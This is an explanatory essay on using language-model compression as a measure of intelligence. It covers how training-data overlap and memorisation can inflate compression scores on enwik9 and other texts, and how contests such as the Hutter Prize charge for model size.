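# Training data overlap and memorisation in compression-based measures of AI intelligence

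## How a language model compresses text and how training overlap changes the result

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. A chatbot writes its replies by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities. A lossless compressor can use the same probabilities to store a file in fewer bits and later restore it exactly. Better predictions make the compressed file smaller, so some researchers treat its size as a measure of intelligence. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, trace this idea from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, through papers of the late 1990s, to recent experiments on large models.

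Language models learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, where the usual test files also appear. If the training data included the test text or something close to it, which researchers call overlap or contamination, a small compressed file may mean only that the model has stored the text. How much overlap can distort a score depends on how probabilities turn into bits.

### From predictions to bits

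A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before it. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers run it over a huge body of text and keep adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it, usually billions of them) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the training text of Meta's first Llama models at about 1 trillion tokens and that of the Llama 4 family at up to 40 trillion.

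A token that had probability p costs −log₂ p bits. At probability 1/2 that is 1 bit, at 1/8 it is 3 bits, and at 0.99 it is about 0.014 bits. The code length of a text x is the sum over its tokens:

L(x) = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ given x₁) − … = −log₂ p(x)

Here p(x), the product of all the token probabilities, is the probability of the whole text under the model. Pretraining minimises the average code length over the training data, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling is Compression*, so training a language model also trains a compressor. Training therefore reduces the code length of the documents in the training data, whether or not it does so for other documents.

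Arithmetic coding turns the probabilities into a string of bits. Delétang and colleagues illustrate this by encoding the message AIXI, using an alphabet of three letters, A, I and X. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model assigns A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45, I gets 0.45 to 0.75, and X gets the rest. The first letter is A, so the encoder keeps 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model's probabilities for A, I and X are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which divide the remaining interval at 0.09 and 0.36. The next letter is I, so the encoder keeps 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters, X and I, narrow the interval to between 0.322 and 0.341.

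The encoder now has to specify a number inside that interval. Each binary digit halves the range, so 0 means the lower half of the line, 01 the upper half of that half, and so on. The first string whose whole range fits inside the interval is 0101010, which covers 0.328125 to 0.3359375. These seven bits replace the 32 that four letters take up as ordinary bytes. To decode them, the receiver runs an identical copy of the model. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter was A. The model's probabilities after A then show that the second was I, and so on to the end. Because the receiver needs a copy of the model, some contests add the model's size to the compressed size.

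The width of the final interval is the product of the letters' probabilities, here about 0.019, and −log₂ 0.019 is 5.7. The code is 1.3 bits longer than this because of rounding. Mazor and colleagues put the guaranteed maximum at −log₂ p(x) + 2 bits, with the 2 bits added only once, however long the text is. Researchers therefore don't need to run the coder, so they report the sum of the log-probabilities.

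Averaged over everything a source might produce, the same bound becomes H + KL + 2. H is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that no model can remove, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the excess due to the model's errors. Shannon proved that no code can have an average length below H. This limit applies only to the average, so a model that has stored one particular text can code that text in far fewer bits. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial language in which a sequence takes 35.44 bits before any learning, and perfect knowledge of the rules can reduce that to 20.93 bits but no further.

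Mazor and colleagues prove that good compression also gives good prediction for compressors that preserve the alphabetical order of their inputs, as arithmetic coding does. This does not hold for compressors in general if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, which most cryptographers believe exist). Some sources would then have an ideal, fast compressor but no fast predictor nearly as good. Language models compress text with arithmetic coding, so their compression and prediction abilities are equivalent to within two bits.

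### Bits per byte, compression rate and perplexity

Raw code length grows with the text, so people divide it by something. For a text of B bytes and N tokens with code length L:

- bits per byte = L / B
- compression rate = L / (8B), as a percentage
- perplexity = 2^(L / N)

A byte is 8 bits, so a compression rate of 10% is the same result as 0.8 bits per byte. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 9 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it faced nine equally likely tokens. Perplexity can be calculated from the code length and the token count, so it adds no information to them. Developers usually report training loss per token in natural-log units, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts to bits per byte by multiplying by tokens per byte and dividing by ln 2.

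A text has a fixed number of bytes, but its number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, so perplexities are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) therefore recommends bits per byte as a tokenizer-independent measure. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it is not fully independent. Bits per byte is tokens per byte times bits per token. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens uses log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary increases bits per token and reduces tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the product is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so some models score better than others before any training.

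Schaeffer and Koyejo also studied 85 trained versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte on the benchmark's own text and the benchmark score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. A strongly negative correlation would mean that better compressors score higher. The correlation is weak partly because code length includes every bit needed to encode the correct answer, including its format, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option ranks first. This is a problem for comparisons between models, but it matters much less when comparing one model's code lengths on texts inside and outside its training data, because the tokenizer stays the same.

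### Why compression might indicate intelligence

Marcus Hutter, who funds a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, argues in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* that better compression provably means better prediction, and that predicting one's surroundings well is key to acting well. For example, a run of 1,000 digits of π looks random, but someone who recognises it can replace it with a short program that also gives the next digit. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argues from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If a machine could compute P(s), the probability that people would write s, for every string s, it could calculate the probability that a person would answer question q with a as P(qa)/P(q). A machine that picked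 its answers with those probabilities would pass the test.

Mahoney's argument depends on a model having good probabilities for all strings. A model can have excellent probabilities for the strings in its training data and mediocre ones for everything else, and a test on training text will not reveal the difference. Mahoney recognised a similar problem in 2006. People can judge a sentence they have never seen by its grammar and meaning, but a program with a text collection the size of Google's could just count how often the sentence occurs. This was one reason for limiting the benchmark to a gigabyte. Hutter's answers to contestants also mention the possibility of a "gargantuan" neural network trained on all of Wikipedia or the whole internet. That was a hypothetical worry at the time of the first contest in 2006, but training on such large collections is now the normal way to build a language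 model.

### Kolmogorov complexity with and without the model

The ideal behind both arguments is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. K is tiny for a million digits of π but almost certainly close to a million bits for a million coin flips. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

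No program can compute K, and Mahoney gives a short proof. If one could, a small program could go through all strings in order, find the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits, and print it. But that program would itself describe the string in fewer than 10,000 bits, which is a contradiction. Real compressors therefore give only upper bounds on K, and nobody can be sure that a bound is tight.

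The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has y as an input "for free" (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic information theory*). If y is a trained language model, one program that prints x consists of a small arithmetic decoder and the L(x) bits of compressed text. L(x) plus a small constant is therefore an upper bound on K(x given the model), which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate using the model's code length.

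Adding a text x to a model's training set can lower K(x given the model), but it doesn't change K(x), which is a property of the text alone. If the model holds a copy of x, a short program can retrieve it, so K(x given the model) can fall almost to zero. The raw compression rate, which leaves out the size of the model, estimates K(x given the model).

A theorem in Shen's *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) says that for any fixed y, K(x) and K(x given y) differ by at most a constant. The constant depends on y and can be about as large as the shortest description of y. Here y is the language model, and a model with 8 billion parameters takes up around 32 gigabytes, by Morris and colleagues' figure. The standard Wikipedia test file enwik9, the first billion bytes of a dump from March 2006, is one gigabyte. A constant of 32 gigabytes would exceed the size of the whole test file, so the theorem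 does not rule out a large effect from training overlap.

### A passage that costs 800 bits or 50

In an invented but plausible example, a tokenizer cuts a passage of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, into 250 tokens. A model whose training data did not include the passage might give it a code length of 800 bits, which is a compression rate of 10% and an average of 3.2 bits per token. A model that has memorised the passage might need only 50 bits, or about 0.6%. It could use 3.2 bits for each of the first ten tokens, which are enough to identify the passage, and then give each of the other 240 tokens a probability of 95%. The first ten tokens would take 32 bits and the rest about 18.

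Now suppose that a test corpus consists of such passages and that the model has memorised a tenth of them.

| | Bits per passage | Compression rate | Bits per byte | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages memorised | 800 | 10% | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| All passages memorised | 50 | 0.6% | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| A tenth memorised | 725 | 9.1% | 0.725 | 7.5 |

The average rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.625%, or about 9.1%. The score has improved by roughly a tenth, but the model is no better at predicting anything new. The same change appears as a 19% fall in perplexity, about twice as large, only because perplexity grows exponentially with the rate. If 1% of the text were memorised, the rate would be 9.9%, a difference few people would care about. If half were memorised, it would be 5.3%.

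A real improvement can produce the same score. A second model that had learned more about language and the world, and so coded every passage in 725 bits, would also score 9.1%. An average over old text cannot distinguish this model from the partial memoriser. On text written after both models were trained, the better model would still need 725 bits per passage, while the partial memoriser would need 800. Code lengths for individual passages would also distinguish them in this case, because only the memoriser would have a cluster of passages near 50 bits, but real memorisation seldom produces such a clear separation.

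### Exact copies, near copies, paraphrases and shared facts

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training item as an exact duplicate if it contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. An exact duplicate includes all the text that a model has to predict in a compression test, including the punctuation. One copy does not guarantee that the model will memorise the text, but memorisation becomes much more likely as the number of copies increases.

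Near copies are the same text with some words changed, added or moved. Wikipedia contains many, such as its articles on French communes, which follow one template with a different name and a few different details each time (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026, *The mosaic memory of large language models*). To measure the effect of near copies, Shilov and colleagues added invented 100-token passages and altered versions of them to the training data of four small models, then tested how well the models' probabilities revealed that the passages had been in the training data. An altered version with 10% of its tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy. With half of its tokens replaced, it had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect.

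In the same experiments, a paraphrase contributed 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on which model had written it. The paraphrases that contributed most were those that kept the most of the original's phrases. A copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random contributed more than a paraphrase (0.43), even though the replacements wrecked its meaning. This fits a compression test, which rewards predicting the exact words, because someone who knows what a paragraph is about still needs bits to encode its wording.

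These models had roughly one to three billion parameters, though, and Shilov and colleagues allow that larger ones may behave differently. Kazdan and colleagues give some reason to expect a difference. They took 1,000 web documents, altered or translated them, and compared the direction in which each version would push a model's parameters during training. For weak models, several kinds of altered version resembled the original no more than an unrelated document did. For stronger models, the directions lined up, even for translations into Chinese, French and German. This is evidence about what a model learns from a paraphrase, but it doesn't show whether the model can then recite the original, so I don't think it overturns the lower figures for wording.

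Paraphrases are also hard to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader category, the semantic duplicate, for a training item that teaches the solution to a test item in different words. One of their examples is a pair of quite different Python functions that both flatten a nested list. They ran AI developers' published filters and some standard baselines on the duplicates they had found, and the best single method removed 6.5% of them.

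The last kind of overlap is text that states the same facts in different words. A newspaper obituary and a Wikipedia biography may give the same birth year but have almost no phrases in common. Training on the obituary may save a model a few bits on the digits of the year, but the rest of the biography takes as many bits as before. *Excess Separability* (2026) counts a test question's source document, and later discussion of the benchmark, as forms of contamination, since both can raise scores. This is sensible for question-answering benchmarks but seems too strict for compression of an encyclopedia, because a model with no prior exposure to any of the encyclopedia's facts would have learned almost nothing about the world.

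## Charging for the size of the model

A model that has memorised a passage can code it in 50 bits only because its parameters hold the rest. If the parameters also count towards the compressed size, memorising the passage saves nothing. The usual way to count them is a two-part code, which consists of a description of the model M followed by the data X encoded with that model. Its total length is

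L(M) + log₂ 1/P(X given M)

Here log₂ 1/P(X given M) is the code length, and L(M) is the size of the model, including the program that runs it.

Unlike the raw code length, this total is an upper bound on K(X), because someone who starts with only a computer can reconstruct X from the two parts. Training doesn't change K(X), so under a two-part code contestants can train on the test text as much as they like. Mahoney designed the Large Text Compression Benchmark on this principle, and each new record lowers the known upper bound on the complexity of one fixed file.

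### Why a discount on model size fails

In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's answers to contestants, Hutter compares two extreme models of enwik9. One gives enwik9 a probability of 1 and every other file a probability of 0. It needs no bits for the data, but it has to contain the whole text, so in practice it would be a 1 GB "decompressor" that takes an empty file and prints enwik9. The other model spreads its probability evenly over all files of the same length. It takes up almost no space, but encoding the data takes all 8 billion bits. A good model is between these extremes.

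Hutter argues that any charge smaller than the model's full code length would make the storing model win. Suppose that model size counted at half price. Let C be the size of a model, D the code length of the data under it, and K the smallest possible total, so that C + D is at least K for every model. The score is then

D + C/2 = (C + D)/2 + D/2 ≥ K/2 + D/2

A model that holds the entire text in its shortest form has D = 0 and C = K, ignoring small constants. It scores K/2, and no model can do better. The Hutter Prize record is about 100 MB, nearly all of it compressed text. An entrant could easily declare that text part of the model and score about 50 MB without predicting any better.

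If model size counted double, entrants could lower their total by moving everything out of the model and into the compressed data. The best choice would be what Hutter calls Solomonoff's universal distribution, a weighted mixture of the predictions of all possible programs, which has a short description and contains nothing specific to enwik9. When model size counts only once, a bit adds the same amount to the total in either place. Entrants may therefore memorise as much as they like, but they gain nothing by it, and the total can't be used to tell how much text a model has stored.

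Counting parameters instead of bytes can understate a model's size. Two common statistical penalties, AIC and BIC, depend on how many parameters a model has. Hutter points out that the digits of a single real number could encode all of enwik9, and that the penalty for this one parameter would be 1 under AIC and about 15 under BIC. A file containing those digits would be as large as the text.

Machine learning researchers more often guard against memorisation by testing on data they kept out of training. Hutter objects that if someone downloaded all the text on the internet and split it at random, many documents would have copies in both the training and test sets. A secret test file might leak, and nobody could be certain that it hadn't. Mahoney also considered using an unpublished file, but he wanted the public to be able to verify the results.

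### The two Wikipedia contests

Both contests ask for a lossless compression of enwik9. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the combined size of the compressed file and a zip archive of the decompressor and everything it needs, such as dictionaries, configuration files and any libraries that Windows does not normally include. The length of any settings the user must type in for decompression also counts. The decompressor must work without a network connection, but it can use any amount of time and memory.

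The Hutter Prize also counts the compressor. An entrant submits a compressor and the self-extracting archive it produces, and the score is the sum of their sizes. If the decompressor is a separate program, the score is usually the compressor, plus twice the decompressor, plus the archive. Hutter has two reasons for counting the compressor. A handmade table of words then adds two or three times as much to the score, which encourages programs that learn such a table from the text. And if the compressor weren't counted, someone could use unlimited computing time to make an archive and then submit a "compressor" that merely contains it.

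The difference is small for current programs. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists the program fx2-cmix at 110,351,665 bytes. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the same program at a total of 110,793,128 bytes, about 0.4% more.

The prize limits entries to 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk space and about 49 hours on the committee's test laptop. It forbids graphics processors (the chips usually used to train neural networks) and any outside information. A winner must improve the record by at least 1%, and the prize pays €500,000 multiplied by the percentage improvement.

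Both contests let people tune a program to enwik9, even if it then fails on every other file. The programmer's repeated trials are a form of training on the test text, but anything learned from them has to fit in the program, whose size counts toward the score. Hutter puts the typical decompressor at under 100 KB, or 0.01% of a gigabyte, so tuning can add little information about the text.

| Program | Contest | Total size in bytes | Adjusted rate |
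|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Large Text Compression Benchmark | 322,630,796 | 32.3% |
| cmix-obias | Hutter Prize | 108,521,870 | 10.9% |
| NNCP | Large Text Compression Benchmark | 107,261,318 | 10.7% |
| tufazip | Large Text Compression Benchmark | 105,388,353 | 10.5% |
| fx2-cmix-T | Hutter Prize | 100,424,672 | 10.0% |

Vladimir Ivanov's fx2-cmix-T set the Hutter Prize record on 24 July 2026 and still held it at the end of October. It reduced the total size by 7.5%, after years in which winners had typically gained 1% to 2%. The previous record, *cmix-obias* by David Freelan, had lasted five days. In a forum thread about software to help the judges, James Bowery of the prize committee wrote of a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries (Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*). Hutter estimates that humans might be able to compress enwik9 to 75 MB, based on Shannon's experiments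 in which people guessed the next letter of a text.

### Learning during compression

NNCP and tufazip use a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. tufazip's has 163 million parameters. At two bytes each these would take up 326 MB, three times the program's entire score. They stay out of the total because tufazip uses a prequential code, in which the network learns while it compresses. In the basic version of this method, the network starts untrained:

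1. The sender and the receiver run the same program, which creates the same untrained network on both machines.
2. The sender's network assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and the sender encodes the piece with them.
3. The receiver's network assigns the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the piece.
4. Both networks train on that piece with exactly the same calculations, and so remain identical.
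5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the text ends.

The sender doesn't need to transmit the trained parameters, because the receiver reproduces them by training on the pieces it has already decoded. The total size is the size of the program plus the sum of log₂ 1/P(xₜ given x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all pieces, where each probability comes from a network trained only on earlier pieces. The two machines must produce bit-for-bit identical arithmetic results, so the documentation of *cmix-obias* specifies which generations of processor share the same lookup tables for approximate reciprocals.

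Compressors learned from text as they compressed it long before they contained large neural networks. Mahoney described the best programs of 2006 as building a model of the text compressed so far.

A prequential code still accounts for the model, through the extra bits it uses when early predictions are bad. In a hypothetical file of 1,000 different passages of 8,000 bits each, a network might code the early passages poorly and the last ones in 800 bits each, with an average of 1,000. The total is 1 million bits, which is 200,000 more than if the network had coded every passage in 800 bits. Those extra bits, used while the network was learning, take the place of L(M) in the two-part code.

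Suppose another network stores every passage perfectly but learns nothing that applies to the next one. If it were trained on the whole file before the test, it would need almost no bits and would easily beat the first network. The prequential code encodes each passage before the network stores it, so every passage takes the full 8,000 bits and the file isn't compressed at all. Hutter recommends online training for this reason, and accepts that its scores will look worse than those from an ordinary test because they include the errors made early in training.

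Memory does help when text recurs in the stream. If 100 of the 1,000 passages were exact copies of earlier ones, a network that remembered the originals might code each copy in 50 bits. The pure memoriser's total would fall from 8 million bits to 7.2 million, and a good learner with the same memory would go from 1 million to about 905,000. This saving uses no outside information, since the first copy was coded in full, and K(X) is also lower for a text that repeats itself. But it is weak evidence of intelligence, because gzip also replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones. Wikipedia contains a lot of this repetition, for example in the template articles on French communes.

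Two programs by Fabrice Bellard show how much a network can gain by learning from a file while compressing it. *ts_zip* uses a language model with 169 million parameters (weights) that has already been trained, mostly on English text. It compresses enwik8 to 13.8 MB and enwik9 to 135.4 MB, not counting the weights. *NNCP* starts untrained and compresses enwik8 to 14.9 MB and enwik9 to 106.6 MB. The pre-trained model does better on enwik8 but much worse on enwik9, which gives NNCP ten times as much text to learn from. The two networks differ in design, so prior training may not explain the whole gap on either file.

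A prequential code gives this protection only if the network starts untrained. If the network has already trained on Wikipedia, its first predictions benefit from what it stored, so its starting weights have to count towards the compressed size. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, describes a compromise that starts with a small pretrained network, stored in 4.33 MB at about one bit per parameter. tufazip copies this network's two trained layers into the twelve layers of the full network, which continues to learn during compression. The 4.33 MB are included in the 105.39 MB total, so the pretrained weights cannot add more than 4.33 MB of information about enwik9, whatever text they were trained on.

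This learning is slow. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 graphics processors and about a week to compress the file, and the same to restore it. These requirements rule it out of the Hutter Prize. By November 2026, a dozen programs that combine a neural network with other predictors had beaten its score.

### How much the choice of code matters

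Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how much the two ways of accounting for a model's size can differ. In their setup, the sender and receiver both have a set of images, and the sender has to transmit a label for what each one shows. The standard CIFAR-10 dataset has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 bits, so sending all of them takes about 166,000 bits.

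For Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 network, a two-part code that sent every weight as a 32-bit number would need more than 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as many as the labels alone. Variational coding, which saves space by sending the weights only as precisely as the data require, took 89,000 bits. A prequential code, which retrains the network as larger and larger portions of the labels become available, took 45,300 bits, or 27% of what the labels alone need. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the prequential code took 4,100 bits instead of 199,000.

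A large file of weights doesn't prove that a network has merely stored its data. L(M) is the length of one particular description of the model, and there may be a far shorter one, such as the training program together with the data already decoded. A high adjusted rate can therefore mean either that the model holds a lot of information or that its description is longer than necessary. The prequential figure depends on how quickly a network learns and on the order of the data, so a model that started slowly and ended up excellent would get a mediocre score.

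### A cap in place of a charge

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest of 2026 limited the size of the model without adding it to the score. The code and the compressed weights together could take up at most 16,000,000 bytes. Entrants had ten minutes to train on eight Nvidia H100 processors and another ten for evaluation. The score was bits per byte on a validation set (text reserved for testing) from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. During evaluation the program could not access the training data, except what fitted within the 16 MB.

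A cap does not penalise size below the limit, so entrants have no reason to leave any bytes unused. It still limits overlap, because 16 MB of code and weights cannot contain more than 128 million bits about the validation text. At 1 bit per byte, close to what good entries achieved, that is enough to store 128 MB of text in compressed form. A smaller validation set could fit entirely within the limit, so the contest also depended on OpenAI's checks of the leading entries and its power to disqualify any that it could not reproduce.

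Some contestants let their programs learn from validation text that they had already scored, as in a prequential code. *SP4096 + Byte-Level PPM Adaptive-λ Mixture (strict-legal gate, full-val)* (OE-GOD, 2026) combined a Transformer with prediction by partial matching, a method from 1984 that looks up which characters followed the same context earlier. The entry reached 1.013 bits per byte, an improvement of 0.074, or about 7%. Partial matching helped mostly with exact repeats, such as web addresses, names in computer code and passages that appeared in more than one document.

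OE-GOD had claimed an improvement of 0.135 and withdrawn it. The corrected entry no longer uses the byte being predicted to decide how much weight to give each predictor. A compressor cannot use that byte, because the decoder doesn't have it yet. People who only add up log-probabilities can miss this mistake, but trying to decompress the file would reveal it immediately.

### When a large model pays for itself

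Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. By Delétang and colleagues' figures it compresses enwik9 to 8.3%, or to about 14,000% with its own size included. On a longer text the same 140 GB would weigh less. If a model of size S has a raw rate r, and a rival of negligible size has a worse rate q, the model pays for itself after

N = S / (q − r)

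With gzip as the baseline, at a rate of 32.3%, this gives 140 GB / 0.24, or about 583 GB of text. This assumes that both rates stay the same on all the added text.

gzip is a weak opponent. Against the 10.0% of fx2-cmix-T the gap is only 1.7 percentage points, and the break-even rises to about 8,000 GB, if that program did equally well on other text. Overlap now matters a great deal. Suppose that Chinchilla's rate on text it had never seen were 10% and that memorised Wikipedia accounted for the difference. The break-even against gzip would hardly move, from 583 GB to 628 GB. Against fx2-cmix-T it would exceed 300,000 GB. A comparison with a weak compressor can survive a good deal of contamination that would wipe out a narrow lead over a strong one.

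The result also depends on how the weights are stored. At four bits per parameter, Chinchilla would take up 35 GB and overtake gzip after about 146 GB of data, if its predictions got no worse.

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar calculation in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*. If one model is 1 TB larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte, it breaks even after about 800 TB of text. Branwen agrees that the size rule is an elegant way to prevent cheating, since stored answers take up as much space in the model as in the archive, but objects that it also excludes the huge models, trained on huge collections, that have driven progress in AI. On a 1 GB file, GPT-5 comes out as "stupider than a cat". Branwen judges that after 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI research, apart from giving it two convenient test files.

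This is a strong argument against using the adjusted rate on one gigabyte to rank today's language models, but a weaker one against counting model size in general. Transformers that learn during compression have done very well on the Large Text Compression Benchmark, where the size rule applies but the hardware limits don't. Branwen cites NNCP as an early example. The rule excludes models that start with hundreds of gigabytes of parameters learned beforehand. Those parameters contain knowledge of English and of the world, and may also contain the test text, but the rule counts their size without distinguishing between the two.

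### Spreading the cost over more text

Hutter suggests two ways to accommodate large networks: train them online, or use a larger and more comprehensive collection of text. Counting the model's size S adds S/N to the compression rate, where N is the size of the text, so the addition shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. At 10 TB of text, Chinchilla's 140 GB would add only 1.4 percentage points. Because a language model can in principle compress an unlimited amount of text, one could argue that counting its size is a technicality and report the raw rate.

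This reasoning removes the charge for model size, but it does not necessarily remove the error from overlap. The model in the earlier example codes new passages at 10% and has memorised a tenth of the test corpus, so it scores 9.1%. Adding nine times as much unseen text reduces the memorised share to 1% and moves the score to 9.9%, close to the true figure of 10%. If the added text instead comes from the training data, and the model has memorised a tenth of that as well, the score stays at 9.1% even though the corpus is ten times larger.

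A fixed model can memorise only a limited amount of text, because its parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. A 140 GB file holds at most 140 GB of information about any text, so over a 14 TB corpus the stored information can lower the rate by at most 1 percentage point. The size charge S/N is therefore also an upper limit on how much memorisation could have contributed. The charge is small enough to ignore only if it is small compared with the difference being measured.

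Bringing the ceiling down to 0.1 points would take 140 TB of text, or about 35 trillion tokens at four bytes each, which is nearly as much as Meta used to train the Llama 4 models. Such a test would be extremely expensive, and a few gigabytes of text that the model cannot have seen would give better evidence.

### Predicting future edits

Branwen's proposed successor to the Hutter Prize would take that text from future Wikipedia edits. Entrants would train on a public snapshot of Wikipedia and submit their systems, which the organisers would later run, frozen, on the edits of the following month or year. A limit on computing power during the test would replace the limit on size. Entrants couldn't store the answers, and Hutter wouldn't have to worry about a leaked test file, because the test text wouldn't exist when the systems were submitted. The public could still verify the results, as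 Mahoney wanted, because Wikipedia's edits are public anyway.

The systems would predict the changes to each article, since the rest of the text is already known. The organisers might first remove vandalism and edit wars. Branwen expects this to be a more interesting task than compressing an old encyclopedia. A system would have to anticipate which topics will grow and which facts will go out of date.

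Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions for free, alongside the text, and their score would be the number of bits they saved beyond those predictions, so copying the champion would earn nothing. Because the test text changes, one month's edits may be easier to predict than another's, which makes raw scores from different months hard to compare. A margin over the champion on the same edits is easier to interpret, although its meaning shifts whenever the champion changes.

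A recent edit can still contain old text. An editor can paste in a paragraph from an old public-domain encyclopedia, or create a hundred articles from one template, and the paragraph or template may already be in a model's training data. The organisers would still have to search the edits for older text, and paraphrases would be hard to find. But the training data could no longer contain a complete copy of the test set, and a model of any size could enter.

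## Compression scores on Wikipedia and other public texts

Branwen's contest is still a proposal. Most published compression scores for language models come from old public text, usually Wikipedia, and leave out the size of the model. The best known are from 2023, when Delétang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested Chinchilla and other models on three 1 GB datasets: enwik9, photographs and recorded speech. A Transformer can process only a limited amount of data at once, so they split the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and had the models compress each chunk without context from the others.

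On enwik9, Chinchilla 70B had a raw compression rate of 8.3%, or about 170 bytes per 2,048-byte chunk. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, had a rate of 8.9%. gzip's rate was 32.3% on the whole file and 48.1% when it had to restart every 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla 70B's rate rose to 14,008.3% when its weights were counted in the compressed size.

The raw figure may slightly overstate compression even without overlap. The large models supplied probabilities for only the 100 most likely next tokens, which Delétang and colleagues rescaled to add up to 1. Rescaling gives those 100 tokens slightly shorter codes and leaves every other token without a code, so a working compressor would need some extra bits for the rare cases when one of the other tokens comes next.

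### How much of Chinchilla's score could be recall

Delétang and colleagues list Wikipedia, other websites, GitHub code and books among the sources of Chinchilla's training data. Some overlap with enwik9 is therefore almost certain, but this doesn't tell us how much of the text Chinchilla memorised. Wikipedia's editors revised the articles for some 15 years between the enwik9 dump and Chinchilla's training, so the overlap probably consists largely of near copies. enwik9 is also a raw dump full of tags and timestamps, which developers often remove from training text.

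Chinchilla's rate of 8.3% is far above the roughly 0.4% that complete recall would give if, as assumed for the earlier invented passage, a memorised chunk of 2,048 bytes took about 70 bits. The same 8.3% could result from different amounts of memorisation, depending on the model's rate on Wikipedia text it had never seen. If that rate were 9%, the model would have to have memorised about 8% of the chunks. At 10% it would need about 18%, and at 12% about 32%.

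Chinchilla 70B's rate of 8.3% on enwik9 does not by itself show memorisation, because Hutter estimates that humans could compress the file to 75 MB, a rate of 7.5%. The Chinchilla models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters scored 11.3%, 10.2% and 8.3%, but this trend does not separate prediction from memorisation, because a larger model both predicts better and memorises more. Separating them directly would require a second Chinchilla, trained in the same way but without Wikipedia or its many copies, and Delétang and colleagues did not test one.

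### The small model that scored 6.4%

One result in the same paper looks even better than Chinchilla's. To compare tokenizers, Delétang and colleagues trained small Transformers on enwik8 and listed their raw rates on enwik9. The largest, with 38 million parameters and no tokenizer, scored 6.4%, although Chinchilla 70B has about 1,800 times as many parameters.

enwik8 is the first tenth of enwik9, so a tenth of the test was training text. Suppose that the model had memorised that tenth perfectly and needed no bits for it. It would still have to compress the other 900 MB to 7.1% to average 6.4%. NNCP, which learns from the whole of enwik9 as it goes along, needs 10.7%. It is hard to believe that a small network could do so much better on unseen articles after training on a tenth of the text.

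The 6.4% may be a rate on enwik8, the training text. The network has ample room to store that file, since it takes up 76 MB at two bytes per parameter and NNCP compresses enwik8 to 14.9 MB. But memorisation would not explain the scores of a network with 200,000 parameters, which are 22.9% in the tokenizer comparison and 30.9% in the paper's main results, supposedly on the same file after the same training. At 0.4 MB, that network is far too small to memorise 8% of enwik8, let alone of enwik9. The two sets of results must differ in some other way as well, perhaps in how long the networks trained. The paper contains no explanation, and the 6.4% cannot be used as evidence about unseen Wikipedia text.

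Memorisation is less of a concern for the small models in the main results. The largest has 3.2 million parameters and scores 17.0%. Its weights take up 6.4 MB, so stored text could have lowered its rate on enwik9 by at most 0.64 percentage points.

### Images and audio

The other two datasets, one of images and one of speech, test Chinchilla on material that a text model is very unlikely to have seen. Delétang and colleagues took patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, converted them to greyscale, and stored the brightness of each pixel as one byte, row by row. They took the speech from LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings, and stored each audio sample as one byte. To make the bytes readable as text, they halved each value so that it matched one of the 128 ASCII characters, and added the lost bit to the compressed file.

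| Compressor | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% |
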